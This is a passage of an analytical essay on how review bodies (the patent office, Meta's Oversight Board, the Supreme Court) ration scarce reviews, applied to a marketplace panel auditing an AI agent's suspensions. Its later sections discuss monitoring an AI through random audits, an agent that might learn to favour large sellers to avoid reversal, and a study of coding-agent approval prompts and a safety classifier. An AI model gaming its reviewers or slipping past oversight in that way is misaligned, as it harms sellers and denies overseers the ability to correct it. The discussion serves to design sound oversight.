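In March 2025 Coke Morgan Stewart, acting Director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, announced that she would use her discretion to deny petitions for review to manage the Patent Trial and Appeal Board's workload. She wanted to be sure the Board had time to hear appeals from people whose patent applications the office had rejected. In October 2025 the new Director, John Squires, took over all decisions on opening inter partes reviews.

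In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, from October 2025 to June 2026, the Director ruled on discretionary grounds in 681 cases. He denied 407 and referred 274 to be considered on the merits. Separately, the office decided 416 cases on the merits or other considerations and opened 314. Altogether it opened 38% of 823 challenges, down from 68% in fiscal 2024 and 50% in fiscal 2025.

The office opened about 75% of the challenges that got past the discretionary stage. If the 407 refused challenges had been equally strong, the office would have opened about 300 of them. The Director may have tended to refuse weaker cases, so the true number may be lower, but he probably turned away many challenges that would otherwise have gone ahead.

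### Did discretion discourage people from applying?

Companies filed 420 petitions for inter partes review from June to September 2025, or 105 a month. Over the next nine months they filed 355, or about 39 a month, a fall of more than 60%.

Discretion could cause this by lowering a petition's chance of success. Suppose a petition costs $400,000 to prepare and is worth $1 million to the challenger if the office opens the case. With a 68% chance of success, the challenger expects to gain $280,000. With a 38% chance, the challenger expects to lose $20,000 and doesn't file. These costs and benefits are invented, but any challenger has to make a similar calculation.

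Some companies may also have hurried to file before October, which would exaggerate the fall, but this probably isn't the main explanation. In fiscal 2022 to 2024 the office made more than 90 decisions a month on whether to open a challenge, so the summer of 2025 was not far above the usual level, while the months that followed were well below it. The timing also suggests that discretion mattered. IPWatchdog reports that from April 2025, just after Stewart's announcement, denials outnumbered grants in every month except May, when they were about even.

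Other changes make the effect hard to measure. The office restored a requirement that, before a case opens, challengers name everyone with a real interest in it. In March 2026 Squires said he would also consider the extent to which the products involved were made and sold in the United States. The filing figures can't show how many companies decided not to file because of each change, or how many did so for commercial reasons unrelated to the office.

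Fewer petitions can be a good result if the ones not filed were weak. But a company with a strong challenge will also stay away if it expects a refusal for reasons unrelated to the merits. Patent applicants may have gained from the policy. IPWatchdog reports that their average wait for an appeal fell from 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine months in April 2026, although officials also credited careful case management.

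The marketplace could easily misread a similar fall in petitions. If sellers stopped sending them because its panel refused most of them, a manager might wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds the Oversight Board through a trust and must carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. After exhausting Meta's own appeals, users have 15 days to petition the Board. Meta can also refer cases, but the Board's bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) allow it to reject them.

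The Oversight Board receives far more requests for review than the Supreme Court or the patent office. According to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), it received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023, including eight referred by Meta. The Board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. This is only a rough estimate of an appeal's chance of being chosen, because one decision can cover several appeals and some decisions may concern appeals from the previous year.

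Of the 65 decisions, 32 were standard, two were expedited and 31 were "summary" decisions. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that a summary decision analyses a case in which Meta changed its mind after the Board had selected it. So in nearly half of its decisions, the Board got Meta to reconsider just by selecting the case. Similarly, the marketplace's staff might reopen an obviously wrong suspension as soon as the panel asked for the file.

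The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) describes how the Board selects a few dozen cases from half a million appeals. Staff filter the appeals with software, read the rest and draw up a longlist. A committee of Board members cuts the longlist to a shortlist. Meta's lawyers can then remove cases the Board isn't allowed to hear, such as those in which a ruling could expose Meta to criminal liability. The committee chooses from the remaining cases, aiming for consensus but needing only a majority. Under the bylaws, the committee normally has 90 days to choose, and a majority of the full Board can override the committee.

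At this volume, the people who set the filter have more influence than those who vote at the end, because the committee can't choose a case it never sees. The *Rulebook* provides a partial check. Staff give the committee statistics on the appeals they left out, and the committee can adjust the criteria if it wants to see more. Staff also count the cases that Meta's lawyers remove. The marketplace would need a similar count if its lawyers could remove cases.

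The Oversight Board chooses cases mainly by importance. Under its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024), it looks for cases that could set precedents, matter to public debate, affect many people and come from a range of regions and languages. It also has seven priorities, including the accuracy of automated enforcement and the fair treatment of users. Users who petition can explain why Meta was wrong, why the Board should hear the case and how the decision could affect others. Being asked about the effect on others would help the phone seller, who might not otherwise mention that other dealers use the same supplier.

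Meta's Oversight Board notifies users when it doesn't select their cases, but its bylaws don't require it to give reasons. Those users can't petition again about the same content. The selection committee must document its criteria, as well as the number and types of cases that users submit, that Meta submits and that the Board selects. The Board publishes some of these figures in its annual report.

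Only someone with an active Facebook or Instagram account can petition the Board. This rule may exclude few people in disputes about a single post. Copying it would be a serious mistake for the marketplace if its agent suspends accounts, because the rule could then exclude every seller with a reason to petition.

### Choosing by importance or by likely error

The marketplace's panel could choose important cases, as the Supreme Court and the Oversight Board do, or cases in which the agent was probably wrong. Signs of error include a document the agent never saw, a different decision from a second model, and a run of recent reversals in similar cases.

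If the panel chooses the cases most likely to contain errors, more of its 200 reviews will return a shop to someone who should never have lost it. But it may also spend 150 of them on nearly identical mistakes about blurred invoices, when the first few would have revealed the problem. If it chooses the most important cases, it may spend a week on a difficult question that the agent answered correctly while dozens of simple mistakes go uncorrected.

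The panel could keep two lists, one for new questions and one for simple mistakes, each with its own criteria, and let a petition qualify for either. It should also reserve a share of its reviews for each list. Senior reviewers are likely to find new questions more interesting than misread invoices, so without a reserved share they could gradually review fewer simple mistakes. Certiorari began as a safeguard against careless courts, yet the Supreme Court now rarely takes a case simply because a lower court made a mistake. How large each share should be depends on the value of each kind of review.

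Sellers need to see whatever criteria the panel adopts. The Oversight Board encourages users to consider its priorities when they explain their appeals. But publishing very exact criteria makes them easier to exploit. If every petition with a new document moved to the top of the list, fraudsters would soon attach new documents.

### How many votes should admit a case

Existing bodies differ widely in how much support a case needs to be heard. At the patent office, one official decides. At the Oversight Board, a majority of the selection committee has to agree. At the Supreme Court, four of the nine justices are enough, and this "rule of four" lets a minority have a case heard even if the other justices would rather not hear it.

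A simple model shows what the marketplace would gain or lose under different rules. Suppose five panel members read every petition independently. Each has a 30% chance of wanting to hear a petition from a wrongly suspended seller and a 5% chance of wanting to hear a weak one. In a quiet month the panel receives 310 petitions, including 100 from wrongly suspended sellers. In a busy month it receives 5,000, including 1,000 from wrongly suspended sellers.

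| Votes needed | Wrongly suspended sellers admitted | Weak petitions admitted | Cases in a quiet month | Cases in a busy month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 83% | 23% | 131 | 1,737 |
| Two of five | 47% | 2% | 52 | 562 |
| Three of five | 16% | 0.1% | 17 | 168 |

In the quiet month, the panel can let any single member admit a case and still have 69 reviews to spare. If it required a majority, it would turn away 84 of the 100 wrongly suspended sellers and leave most of its time unused. In the busy month, only the majority rule keeps the panel within its limit of 200 reviews, and about 840 wrongly suspended sellers get no review. The panel should therefore adjust the number of votes needed to admit a case according to the number of petitions, and publish each change.

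In the model, the members judge independently. If all five rely on the same memo, as justices may with the clerks' pool, they will share its mistakes and behave more like a single reader. But if five people each read 5,000 petitions a month, at two minutes per petition, they would spend more than 800 hours in total, so a busy panel will need staff or software to do the first reading.

Any member's ability to rescue a petition then matters most. A justice can add any petition to the discuss list, but this helps a petitioner only if somebody in the justice's office notices the case. At the marketplace, members could receive a short summary of every petition the screeners propose to refuse. If the marketplace uses an AI system to screen petitions, that system should not be built on the same model as the agent, because both might misread the same invoices in the same way.

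### Reasons for refusal and a public log

Giving reasons takes time that the panel could spend on reviews. A reason can also sound like a ruling on the merits, and a disappointed seller may want to argue with it. Hartnett suggests that the Supreme Court has another motive for secrecy, since publishing the votes could expose "defensive denials," in which a justice votes against hearing a case for fear that the Court would decide it the wrong way.

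The marketplace could avoid most of the work of explaining refusals by having the panel pick from a short list of reasons. For example, the petition may raise a question that the panel has already settled, fall outside its authority or contain no evidence that the agent hadn't already considered. The panel may also have run out of time, in which case it should say so. If choosing and checking a reason takes three minutes, 110 refusals would take five and a half hours and 4,800 would take 240 hours, so in a busy month the screeners would have to do most of this work.

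Such reasons would be useful to sellers. If the phone seller learns that her petition contained no new evidence, she can ask her supplier for a signed statement. If she learns that the panel ran out of time, she knows that nobody has rejected her evidence. But knowing the reason would help her only if the marketplace let her petition again, which the Oversight Board's rules would not allow.

Even a panel that gives no reasons should count its refusals separately from its rulings on the merits. The USPTO similarly lists the Director's discretionary denials apart from its other denials.

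A public log would let outsiders check how the panel chooses cases. The Supreme Court puts petitions on its website, and since January 2023 it has let outside groups file supporting or opposing briefs without asking permission. The marketplace would have to protect sellers' identities, but it could publish how each case arrived, what kind of seller and question it involved, how the members voted and what they decided. If the panel accepts a case, the marketplace could withhold the votes until the case is over so that the votes don't influence the arguments, as Hartnett suggests for the Court.

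### Favouritism and uneven results

Eisenberg and Mendelson respond to the argument that agency heads should be able to review their agencies' decisions in individual cases. Supporters reason that such decisions often involve policy, for which a politically accountable official should answer, and that review by the agency head makes decisions more consistent and accurate. Eisenberg and Mendelson accept that this review can work for some prominent policy questions, but they object to making it the standard arrangement.

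One of their objections is favouritism, a risk they consider especially serious when the claims are valuable. The public pays little attention to technical decisions, so an official who controls them faces little accountability and can reward friends and punish enemies. In the marketplace, for example, the head of the panel could help a large seller who threatens to leave and ignore a small one whose products compete with the marketplace's own brand, without changing any rules.

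Letting several people admit a case reduces this risk, because no one person can keep an embarrassing case out. It protects less against favours, since a large seller may need only one friend on the panel to get a hearing. The Oversight Board has a useful safeguard: a committee selects the cases, but a separate panel of five members decides each standard case. The Board assigns those members at random as far as availability and eligibility allow, with at least one from the region most affected. The log would also help, because if the panel took 40% of petitions from large sellers and 2% from everyone else, it would have to show that the importance of the cases explained the difference.

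Eisenberg and Mendelson also argue that in a high-volume system, review by a busy agency head may be a haphazard way to make decisions consistent. The marketplace's figures support this argument. The panel reviews 200 of 100,000 suspensions, or 0.2%. If the agent treated two sellers with equivalent evidence differently, a panel that chose its cases at random would have about a four-in-a-million chance of reviewing both.

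The panel can do better by deliberately looking for inconsistent decisions, as the Supreme Court does when it takes a case because lower courts disagree. Software could search the agent's records for pairs of similar cases with opposite outcomes and refer both to the panel. The panel could then decide how later cases of that kind should be handled, provided that its rulings change how the agent behaves. If they don't, the objection still holds, because correcting 200 decisions leaves the other 99,800 unchanged.

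Another objection is that an agency head who can revise individual decisions may be tempted to announce new policies that way, without the public notice and chance to comment that ordinary rulemaking provides. The panel might declare in the phone seller's case that every invoice must show a tax number, and thousands of other sellers would first learn of the rule when the agent suspended them. To reduce this risk, the panel could ask for comments before it rules and apply new requirements only from an announced date. The Oversight Board already invites public comments on cases, and it received more than 3,250 in 2024.

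### The charge of unbounded power

Hartnett objects to certiorari itself, as well as to the risk of its misuse. American courts have traditionally justified their power to strike down laws by saying that they must decide the cases before them and can't apply an unconstitutional law in doing so. The Supreme Court can't easily use this justification, because it chose to decide the case. Hartnett argues that a court that sets its own agenda is exercising will rather than the judgment that judges claim to exercise.

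The legal scholar Dinis Cheian argues that the arrangement is unconstitutional because Congress gave the Court this power without an intelligible principle to guide its use. Hartnett thinks the Court is very unlikely to accept this argument against its own power, but he counts it as another reason to question certiorari.

Tejas Narechania replies that the Court's choices are less arbitrary than they look, because its final opinions sometimes explain why it took a case. He used text analysis of those explanations from 1925 to 2018 to find the terms most closely associated with importance, which included "statute," "constitution," "jurisdiction" and a term for divided lower courts. He acknowledges that this identifies only broad categories and can't explain why the Court takes one case in a category and refuses another. He therefore wants the Court to explain its choices more fully and compare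 them with earlier ones. Kathryn Watts, who applies administrative law principles to certiorari, recommends considering disclosure of the votes and more public participation.

Certiorari might also be defended as a kind of administration, like a court dividing cases among its judges. Hartnett has considered this defence for 25 years and still sees a difference. A court dividing up its cases accepts that it must decide all of them and chooses only which judge will decide each one. The Supreme Court takes some cases from other courts and leaves the rest alone.

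The concern about arbitrary treatment also applies to a private marketplace, though the constitutional part of this debate doesn't, because a marketplace has no power to strike down laws. Two sellers with equally good evidence may send petitions on the same day, and the panel may take one and refuse the other. Published criteria, several voters and short reasons make this less likely and easier to detect, but they can't rule it out as long as the panel is free to refuse.

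Who can change the selection rules also matters. The Oversight Board sets its own criteria and reviews them each year, but Meta can amend the bylaws on who may petition, after consulting the Board and with the trustees' consent. If a marketplace had a similar power and found the number of cases inconvenient, it could reduce that number without changing the panel's criteria, for example by shortening the deadline for petitions.

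Hartnett's distinction also suggests that the marketplace could make its panel's discretion easier to defend by requiring a routine reviewer to examine every petition the panel refuses. The panel would then be choosing only which human looks at the phone seller's invoices, rather than whether any human does.

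## Dividing scarce reviews between selected cases and random checks

The marketplace's panel can use its 200 monthly reviews to correct mistakes, settle wider questions and measure the agent's error rate. How it should divide them depends on what a review achieves in each use.

### What one review is worth

The following formula is only an illustration, but it brings together the main things that make a case worth reviewing:

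value = p·q·(h + n·h′) − (1 − p)·r·h − c

Here p is the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, and q is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision. A mistake in this case does harm h. A ruling may also correct n similar cases, each with harm h′. The chance that the reviewer reverses a correct decision is r, and the cost of the review is c.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent wrongly suspended the phone seller, who will lose $5,000 if her shop stays closed. The reviewer corrects 80% of wrong suspensions but also reverses 5% of right ones, and a review costs $200. The expected benefit of correcting a mistake is 0.2 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $800. If a wrong reversal also does $5,000 of harm, the expected harm is 0.8 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $200. Subtracting that harm and the cost of the review leaves a value of $400. If correcting the mistake would also save 300 other sellers $2,000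 each, that adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 300 × $2,000 = $96,000, and the value rises to $96,400.

A randomly chosen suspension has only a 2% chance of being wrong. With the same reviewer, the expected benefit falls to $80, the expected harm from a wrong reversal rises to $245, and the review is worth −$365. This reviewer would reverse about three correct suspensions for every mistake corrected. With these figures, a single review is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above about 11%. Random checks are therefore a poor way to correct mistakes. They are useful because the marketplace learns from them, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

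The formula also assumes that wrongly reopening a shop does as much harm as wrongly closing one, although a fraudster might cost buyers far more than $5,000. And it assumes that only correct rulings affect other sellers. If a mistaken ruling would also affect the 300 other sellers, at the same $2,000 each, the value of the phone seller's review falls from $96,400 to about $72,400.

A panel that could estimate these values would review cases from most to least valuable until it ran out of time. If the last case it had time for, the 200th, was worth $400, it would turn away a case worth $390, even though reviewing that case would do more good than harm.

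### What 200 reviews can find

If the panel reviews 200 suspensions at random, it should find about four of the 2,000 mistakes. It would find many more by reviewing petitions. Suppose 5% of wrongly suspended sellers petition and 0.4% of rightly suspended sellers do. The panel then receives 492 petitions, 100 from the first group and 392 from the second. Overall, these sellers petition at a somewhat higher rate than American patients appeal. About 20% of the petitioners were wrongly suspended, so reviewing 200 of their petitions would find about 41 mistakes, assuming that the panel recognises every mistake it reads.

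The panel finds ten times as many mistakes because wrongly suspended sellers are 12.5 times as likely to petition as rightly suspended ones. If 1% of each group petitioned, only 2% of petitions would be justified, and the panel would find no more mistakes than in a random sample.

Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that adding appeals can be better than improving trials, because losing parties use what they know to decide whether to appeal, so the higher tribunal hears only some cases. This argument is weaker for an AI agent. Better trials cost more each time a court holds one, whereas engineers can correct the agent's software once and improve all its later decisions. If they halved its error rate, they would spare 1,000 sellers a month from wrong decisions.

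The panel should treat a petition as a reason to review a case, but not as evidence when deciding it. Shavell's model assumes that an appeals judge considers only what happened at trial and infers nothing from the existence of an appeal. Edward Schwartz criticised this assumption, and Shavell defended it in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996). The marketplace has a practical reason to apply the same rule to its reviewers. If they treated a petition as evidence of innocence, more fraudsters would petition, and petitions would become a weaker sign of a mistake.

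A quick first reading can improve the pool further. In Shavell's example of discretionary review, a first reading is the best choice when the chance of reversal is between about 23% and 69%.

Suppose the marketplace's screeners pass 60% of the justified petitions and 15% of the rest. The panel receives 119 cases, including 60 mistakes. It can spend its other 81 reviews on petitions that failed the screening, where it should find about nine more mistakes. Screening raises the number of mistakes found from 41 to about 69. Even perfect screening couldn't raise it above 100, because the other 1,900 wrongly suspended sellers didn't petition.

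Sellers' reasons for petitioning also differ from society's reasons for wanting a review. Shavell calculates that an appellant who pays only $40,000 of an appeal's $100,000 cost gains from appealing with a 16% chance of success, although society benefits only when the chance is above 40%. If petitions are cheap to file, sellers will similarly submit weak cases. But sellers have little reason to consider the n other people a ruling might help. A seller may give up on her $40 shop even though her case would expose a fault affecting hundreds of others.

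One ruling on such a fault could do more than all the individual corrections. The 41 mistakes found among unscreened petitions are about 2% of the total. If a ruling leads engineers to remove a fault that causes 300 wrong suspensions a month, it spares about seven times as many sellers, and does so every month. Whether that happens depends on how the marketplace applies the ruling to similar cases.

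The panel has to notice the fault first. If 5% of the 300 sellers petition, about 15 petitions will arrive, and about six of them will be among the 200 the panel reviews. If different reviewers handle those six, they may reopen all six shops without seeing the connection. Software that groups petitions by the document or rule behind the suspension would make the pattern easier to see.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

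If the panel reverses 20% of the suspensions it reviews, a newspaper might report that the agent gets a fifth of its suspensions wrong. The same 20% could come from agents with very different error rates, depending on who petitions:

| Wrong suspensions per 100,000 | Wrongly suspended sellers who petition | Rightly suspended sellers who petition | Petitions | Justified petitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
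| 200 | 50% | 0.39% | 492 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 0.40% | 492 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.44% | 492 | 20% |

The reversal rate can change even if the agent keeps making the same mistakes. For example, if clearer suspension notices led 10% of wrongly suspended sellers to petition instead of 5%, the reversal rate would rise from 20% to 34%.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A label is the known outcome of a case, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. In the paper's example, a court can find out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if a judge grants bail. The released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants, so their outcomes don't directly show what the others would have done.

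In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem at a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether software could make better decisions than its loan officers. If the software rejected someone an officer had approved, the repayment record showed who was right, but if it approved someone an officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

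Statistical methods can recover some of the missing information. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between human decision-makers, since a lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have detained. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in some missing labels where experts consistently agree, if their agreement seems to reflect expertise. The marketplace would have to use this second method carefully, because if its screeners always refuse petitions with handwritten invoices, their agreement may reflect either knowledge about such invoices or a shared prejudice.

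D'Amour also explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that calculates limits instead of a single estimate. It assumes first that all the unobserved cases would have turned out badly, then that they would all have turned out well. Applied to the panel's 200 reviews and 41 reversals, this method would show that the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 99.8%, because nobody has reviewed the other 99,800 suspensions. Better statistics can't make up for such a small and unrepresentative set of reviews, so the panel needs to choose some cases differently.

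### What a random sample can reveal

In a random audit, the panel reviews suspensions picked by chance, so sellers who never petition are as likely to be included as those who do. The error rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the rate among all suspensions, but the estimate is imprecise when the sample is small.

If the panel finds four errors in 200 random reviews, its best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 5%. The agent might be wrongly suspending anywhere from 500 to 5,000 sellers a month. A small sample with no errors is even easier to misread. If 5.8% of suspensions were wrong, about one in 20 random samples of 50 would contain no errors.

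Combining months narrows the range of plausible error rates. Fifty random reviews a month add up to 600 in a year, and 12 errors among them would give a range of about 1% to 3.5%. This works only if the agent stays much the same all year. A monthly sample of 50 is also slow to show a deterioration. With an error rate of 2%, the panel would find two or more errors in about a quarter of months by chance, so two errors in one month would be weak evidence that the rate had doubled.

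The precision of a random sample depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the number of decisions. If the marketplace grew to a million suspensions a month, it could still estimate the error rate from 200 reviews almost as precisely as it does now. Caputo (2026) makes a similar argument in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, which proposes that courts check whether American government agencies have properly audited their AI systems. Since one evaluation of a whole system can often serve many decisions, he expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

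An audit also needs accurate reviewers. The reviewer who corrects 80% of wrong suspensions and reverses 5% of right ones would appear to find errors in 6.5% of a random sample, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Most of these apparent errors would be correct suspensions that the reviewer wrongly reversed. If an equally accurate second reviewer independently checked each apparent error, and the panel counted only the errors both found, the figure would be about 1.5%, which is slightly too low but much closer. In a sample of 50, the second reviewer would have only three or so cases to check.

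The panel can learn more about a risky type of case through stratified sampling, dividing decisions into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. Suppose 5,000 suspensions involve scanned foreign invoices, and 1,000 of them are wrong. Another 95,000 suspensions involve no such invoices, and 1,000 of those are wrong. A simple random sample of 100 would include about five foreign-invoice cases, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. If the panel instead takes 50 cases from each group, it should find about ten errors among the foreign invoices and perhaps one or none among the rest.

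The panel has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all invoices, so the estimate is 5% × 20% + 95% × 1.05%, or about 2%. Combining the two groups without weighting would wrongly give about 10%. With these figures, the equal split estimates the overall rate no more precisely than a simple random sample of 100, but it gives much better information about foreign invoices.

Stratification can also help the marketplace test its reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example with 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A sample of 100 with the same defect rate contains only two defective items, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Including more defective items makes the test more informative, as long as whoever interprets the results adjusts for their higher share.

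The audit should cover the agent's clearances as well as its suspensions, because petitions are unlikely to reveal counterfeit sellers whom it wrongly cleared.

### When the decision-maker fears reversal

So far, the panel's choice of cases has not affected how the agent decides. Lower-court judges, however, may decide differently because they expect a higher court to check them. *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) models certiorari as an audit that discourages lower courts from departing from the Supreme Court's doctrine.

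In their model, a lower court that knows all the facts decides whether to exclude evidence from a police search. The higher court knows the lower court's decision and general leanings, but only some of the facts, and has to spend time to learn the rest. Suppose the lower court is more liberal. Both courts want to exclude evidence from very intrusive searches and admit it from mild ones, but they disagree about some searches in between.

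If the liberal court admits the evidence, the conservative higher court never reviews the case, because a court inclined to exclude evidence would admit it only when the search was clearly acceptable. If the liberal court excludes the evidence, the higher court leaves the case alone when the visible facts suggest that the search was so intrusive that the lower court was probably right. It reviews some of the remaining cases at random.

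The necessary rate of review depends on how much the lower court dislikes being reversed. Suppose the lower court values getting its way in a disputed case at 1, and the embarrassment of a reversal is a further loss of d. If it follows the higher court's doctrine, it loses 1. If it defies the doctrine, it loses nothing when the case isn't reviewed and 1 + d when it is. The lower court therefore has no incentive to defy the doctrine once the chance of review reaches 1 ÷ (1 + d). When d is 0.5, as in the paper's example, the higher court must review two-thirds of such cases. As d falls towards zero, it must review nearly all of them.

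Cameron and colleagues tested the model on 273 search cases that litigants appealed to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986, when the Court was mostly more conservative than the courts below. When a lower court had admitted the evidence, the estimated chance of review was near zero for most searches and rose to about 15% for the most intrusive. When a liberal lower court had excluded it, the chance was about 50%. When a more conservative lower court had excluded it, the chance fell from about 50% for less intrusive searches to about 18% for more intrusive ones, though that drop is statistically weak. The results broadly fit the model, but they cover one area of law under one Chief Justice and rely on rough measures of judges' views.

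The model does not fit an AI agent, which has no professional reputation to lose and does not fear reversal. If d is zero, the formula requires the panel to review every disputed case. But if the agent's mistakes come from misreading documents rather than from preferring a different rule, it will go on misreading the same invoices, however often the panel reverses it, until someone corrects the software.

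The agent's operator, however, may fear reversal. If the marketplace's managers like a strict agent because wrong suspensions do them little harm, their position is similar to the lower court's. The panel reviews only 0.2% of suspensions. To deter the managers at that rate, the penalty for a reversal would have to be 499 times what they gained from a wrong suspension. If the panel instead used all 200 reviews on a disputed category of 2,000 suspensions, it would review 10% of them, and a penalty of nine times the gain would be enough. Both figures assume that the panel is independent of the managers and recognises every mistake.

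Fear of reversal can also have bad effects. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, shows in a formal model that an unbiased judge who strongly dislikes reversal may favour litigants with more resources when losing litigants can appeal. Appeals can also let judges put less effort into getting cases right. If engineers trained the agent to avoid reversals, it might similarly learn to be lenient with large sellers, who have more staff to write petitions, and strict with small sellers who rarely complain. Managers who wanted only fewer reversals could also tell the agent to clear more sellers, since nobody petitions against being cleared. Training the agent on random audits of both suspensions and clearances would reduce this bias.

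In the model, a higher court also reviews more cases when each review takes less effort. Cameron and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the Supreme Court rarely hears admiralty cases, which are technically demanding. A senior panel might similarly avoid tedious disputes about foreign tax invoices, but a random sample would include some of them. *Reviewing Fast or Slow*, a paper on the Supreme Court's quick reversals, notes that in models of this kind, every review is a full and laborious rehearing. If the marketplace's staff correct obvious mistakes as soon as the panel asks for a file, the panel can check more cases than the model predicts.

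### Software that learns when to ask

Computer scientists study a similar allocation problem called "learning to defer", in which software learns when to pass a case to a human. A typical moderation system estimates how harmful a post is and uses fixed thresholds to decide whether to remove it and whether to send it for human review, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). The paper models a system that learns from the human reviews, which arrive late when reviewers have a backlog.

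Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, let the threshold vary with the backlog. Their system refers a case if the expected cost of the AI's error exceeds the full cost of another review, including the delay it causes for later cases. Suppose each waiting case costs $10 a day, and the expert has a 50% chance of finishing one on any given day. Under their formula for clearing a queue once new cases stop arriving, adding a case costs $20 in waiting if the queue is empty and $200 if it already holds nine. A case worth referring on a quiet day may therefore not be worth referring on a busy one.

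The software is also subject to a version of the selective labels problem, because it gets data on whether the AI was right only for the cases it refers. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time at a certain confidence level, but its first three reviewed answers at that level happen to be correct. A system that relied on this record might stop referring such cases and never get the reviews that would show it had overestimated the AI's accuracy.

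Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the AI is as inaccurate as the evidence reasonably allows. If the system is expected to make 1,000 decisions, three reviews that find no errors support an assumed accuracy of only about 5%, so the system keeps sending decisions for review. After 100 reviews with no errors, the assumed accuracy is about 92%. In the worst case, the extra loss from having to learn the AI's accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundredfold increase in decisions raises it about tenfold. In tests on mathematics and medical questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts had a backlog and none when they could answer immediately.

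These results assume that the experts are always right and that the AI's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. The marketplace can't fully meet these assumptions. The system also learns only the average accuracy for each level, so it can't identify which of the agent's confident decisions are wrong. Once it has enough evidence that a level is reliable, it may stop checking that level. This is efficient while the agent stays the same, but it would be a mistake after a software update.

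*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents a method that reduces the number of expert answers needed to train a system that refers cases. This could make a referral rule cheaper to build, but the panel would still need a way to ration its 200 reviews once the rule is in use.

### A possible split of the 200 reviews

The marketplace could start with a division like this one. The last column assumes that 20% of petitions are justified and ignores any gain from screening.

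| Use | Reviews a month | Wrong suspensions found |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions and referrals most likely to involve a costly mistake | 110 | About 22 |
| Petitions and referrals that raise a question shared by many cases | 40 | About 8 |
| Random sample | 50 | About 1 |

If the marketplace reviews a random sample instead of spending every review on petitions, about nine sellers a month lose their chance of getting their shops back. The marketplace should be able to justify that loss. The sample provides an estimate of the error rate that doesn't depend on who petitions, and a chance to find faults whose victims don't petition. A fault that causes 300 wrong suspensions a month has only a 14% chance of appearing in one month's sample, but a more than 80% chance of appearing at least once in a year, and the marketplace could then remove it.

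If the marketplace has competent routine reviewers, they could do most of the audit. They might read 200 random cases and send the panel the 13 or so that looked wrong, plus a few of the others to check for missed mistakes. The audit would then cover four times as many cases and use fewer than half as many panel reviews.

The panel should adjust the shares as it learns. It could double the random sample for a month or two after each software update, then reduce it if results are stable. The random sample should never fall to zero, because the panel would then have no independent way of noticing that the agent had become worse.

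The panel might also review more cases in areas with a bad record. The Supreme Court seems to do this. Lindquist, Haire and Songer find in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals* that the Court's audits of the regional appeals courts respond to their rates of dissent and reversal, among other things. But if the panel reviews more phone dealers because it has reversed many of their suspensions, it will find more mistakes about phone dealers and may then review even more of their cases, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes about furniture sellers. The panel can avoid this by comparing categories using only the random sample.

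Someone other than the agent's operator should draw that sample after the agent has made its decisions. If the managers knew in advance which suspensions the panel would check, they could have staff correct those cases first, and the audit would measure the staff's work instead of the agent's.

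## What a reviewer needs for the review to be real

Dividing up the panel's 200 reviews is useful only if reviewers usually recognise a mistake when they read one. Evidence from coding agents suggests that people often don't, at least when they review by answering approval prompts.

### How well people check routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage.

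The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

People also did worse as the prompts accumulated, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's results stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't show how any one person's performance changed.

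Users approve 97% of permission prompts, as mentioned earlier, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's figures from ordinary use. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate is partly justified, and plans may deserve rejection more often. Still, the gap suggests that the same users can object when they review something they understand and care about.

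Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These results call for some caution. Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial codebase, where they had nothing of their own to lose. The flagged sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. People may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, so the comparison can't show that manual approval caused the extra harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

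### Why asking less often is not enough

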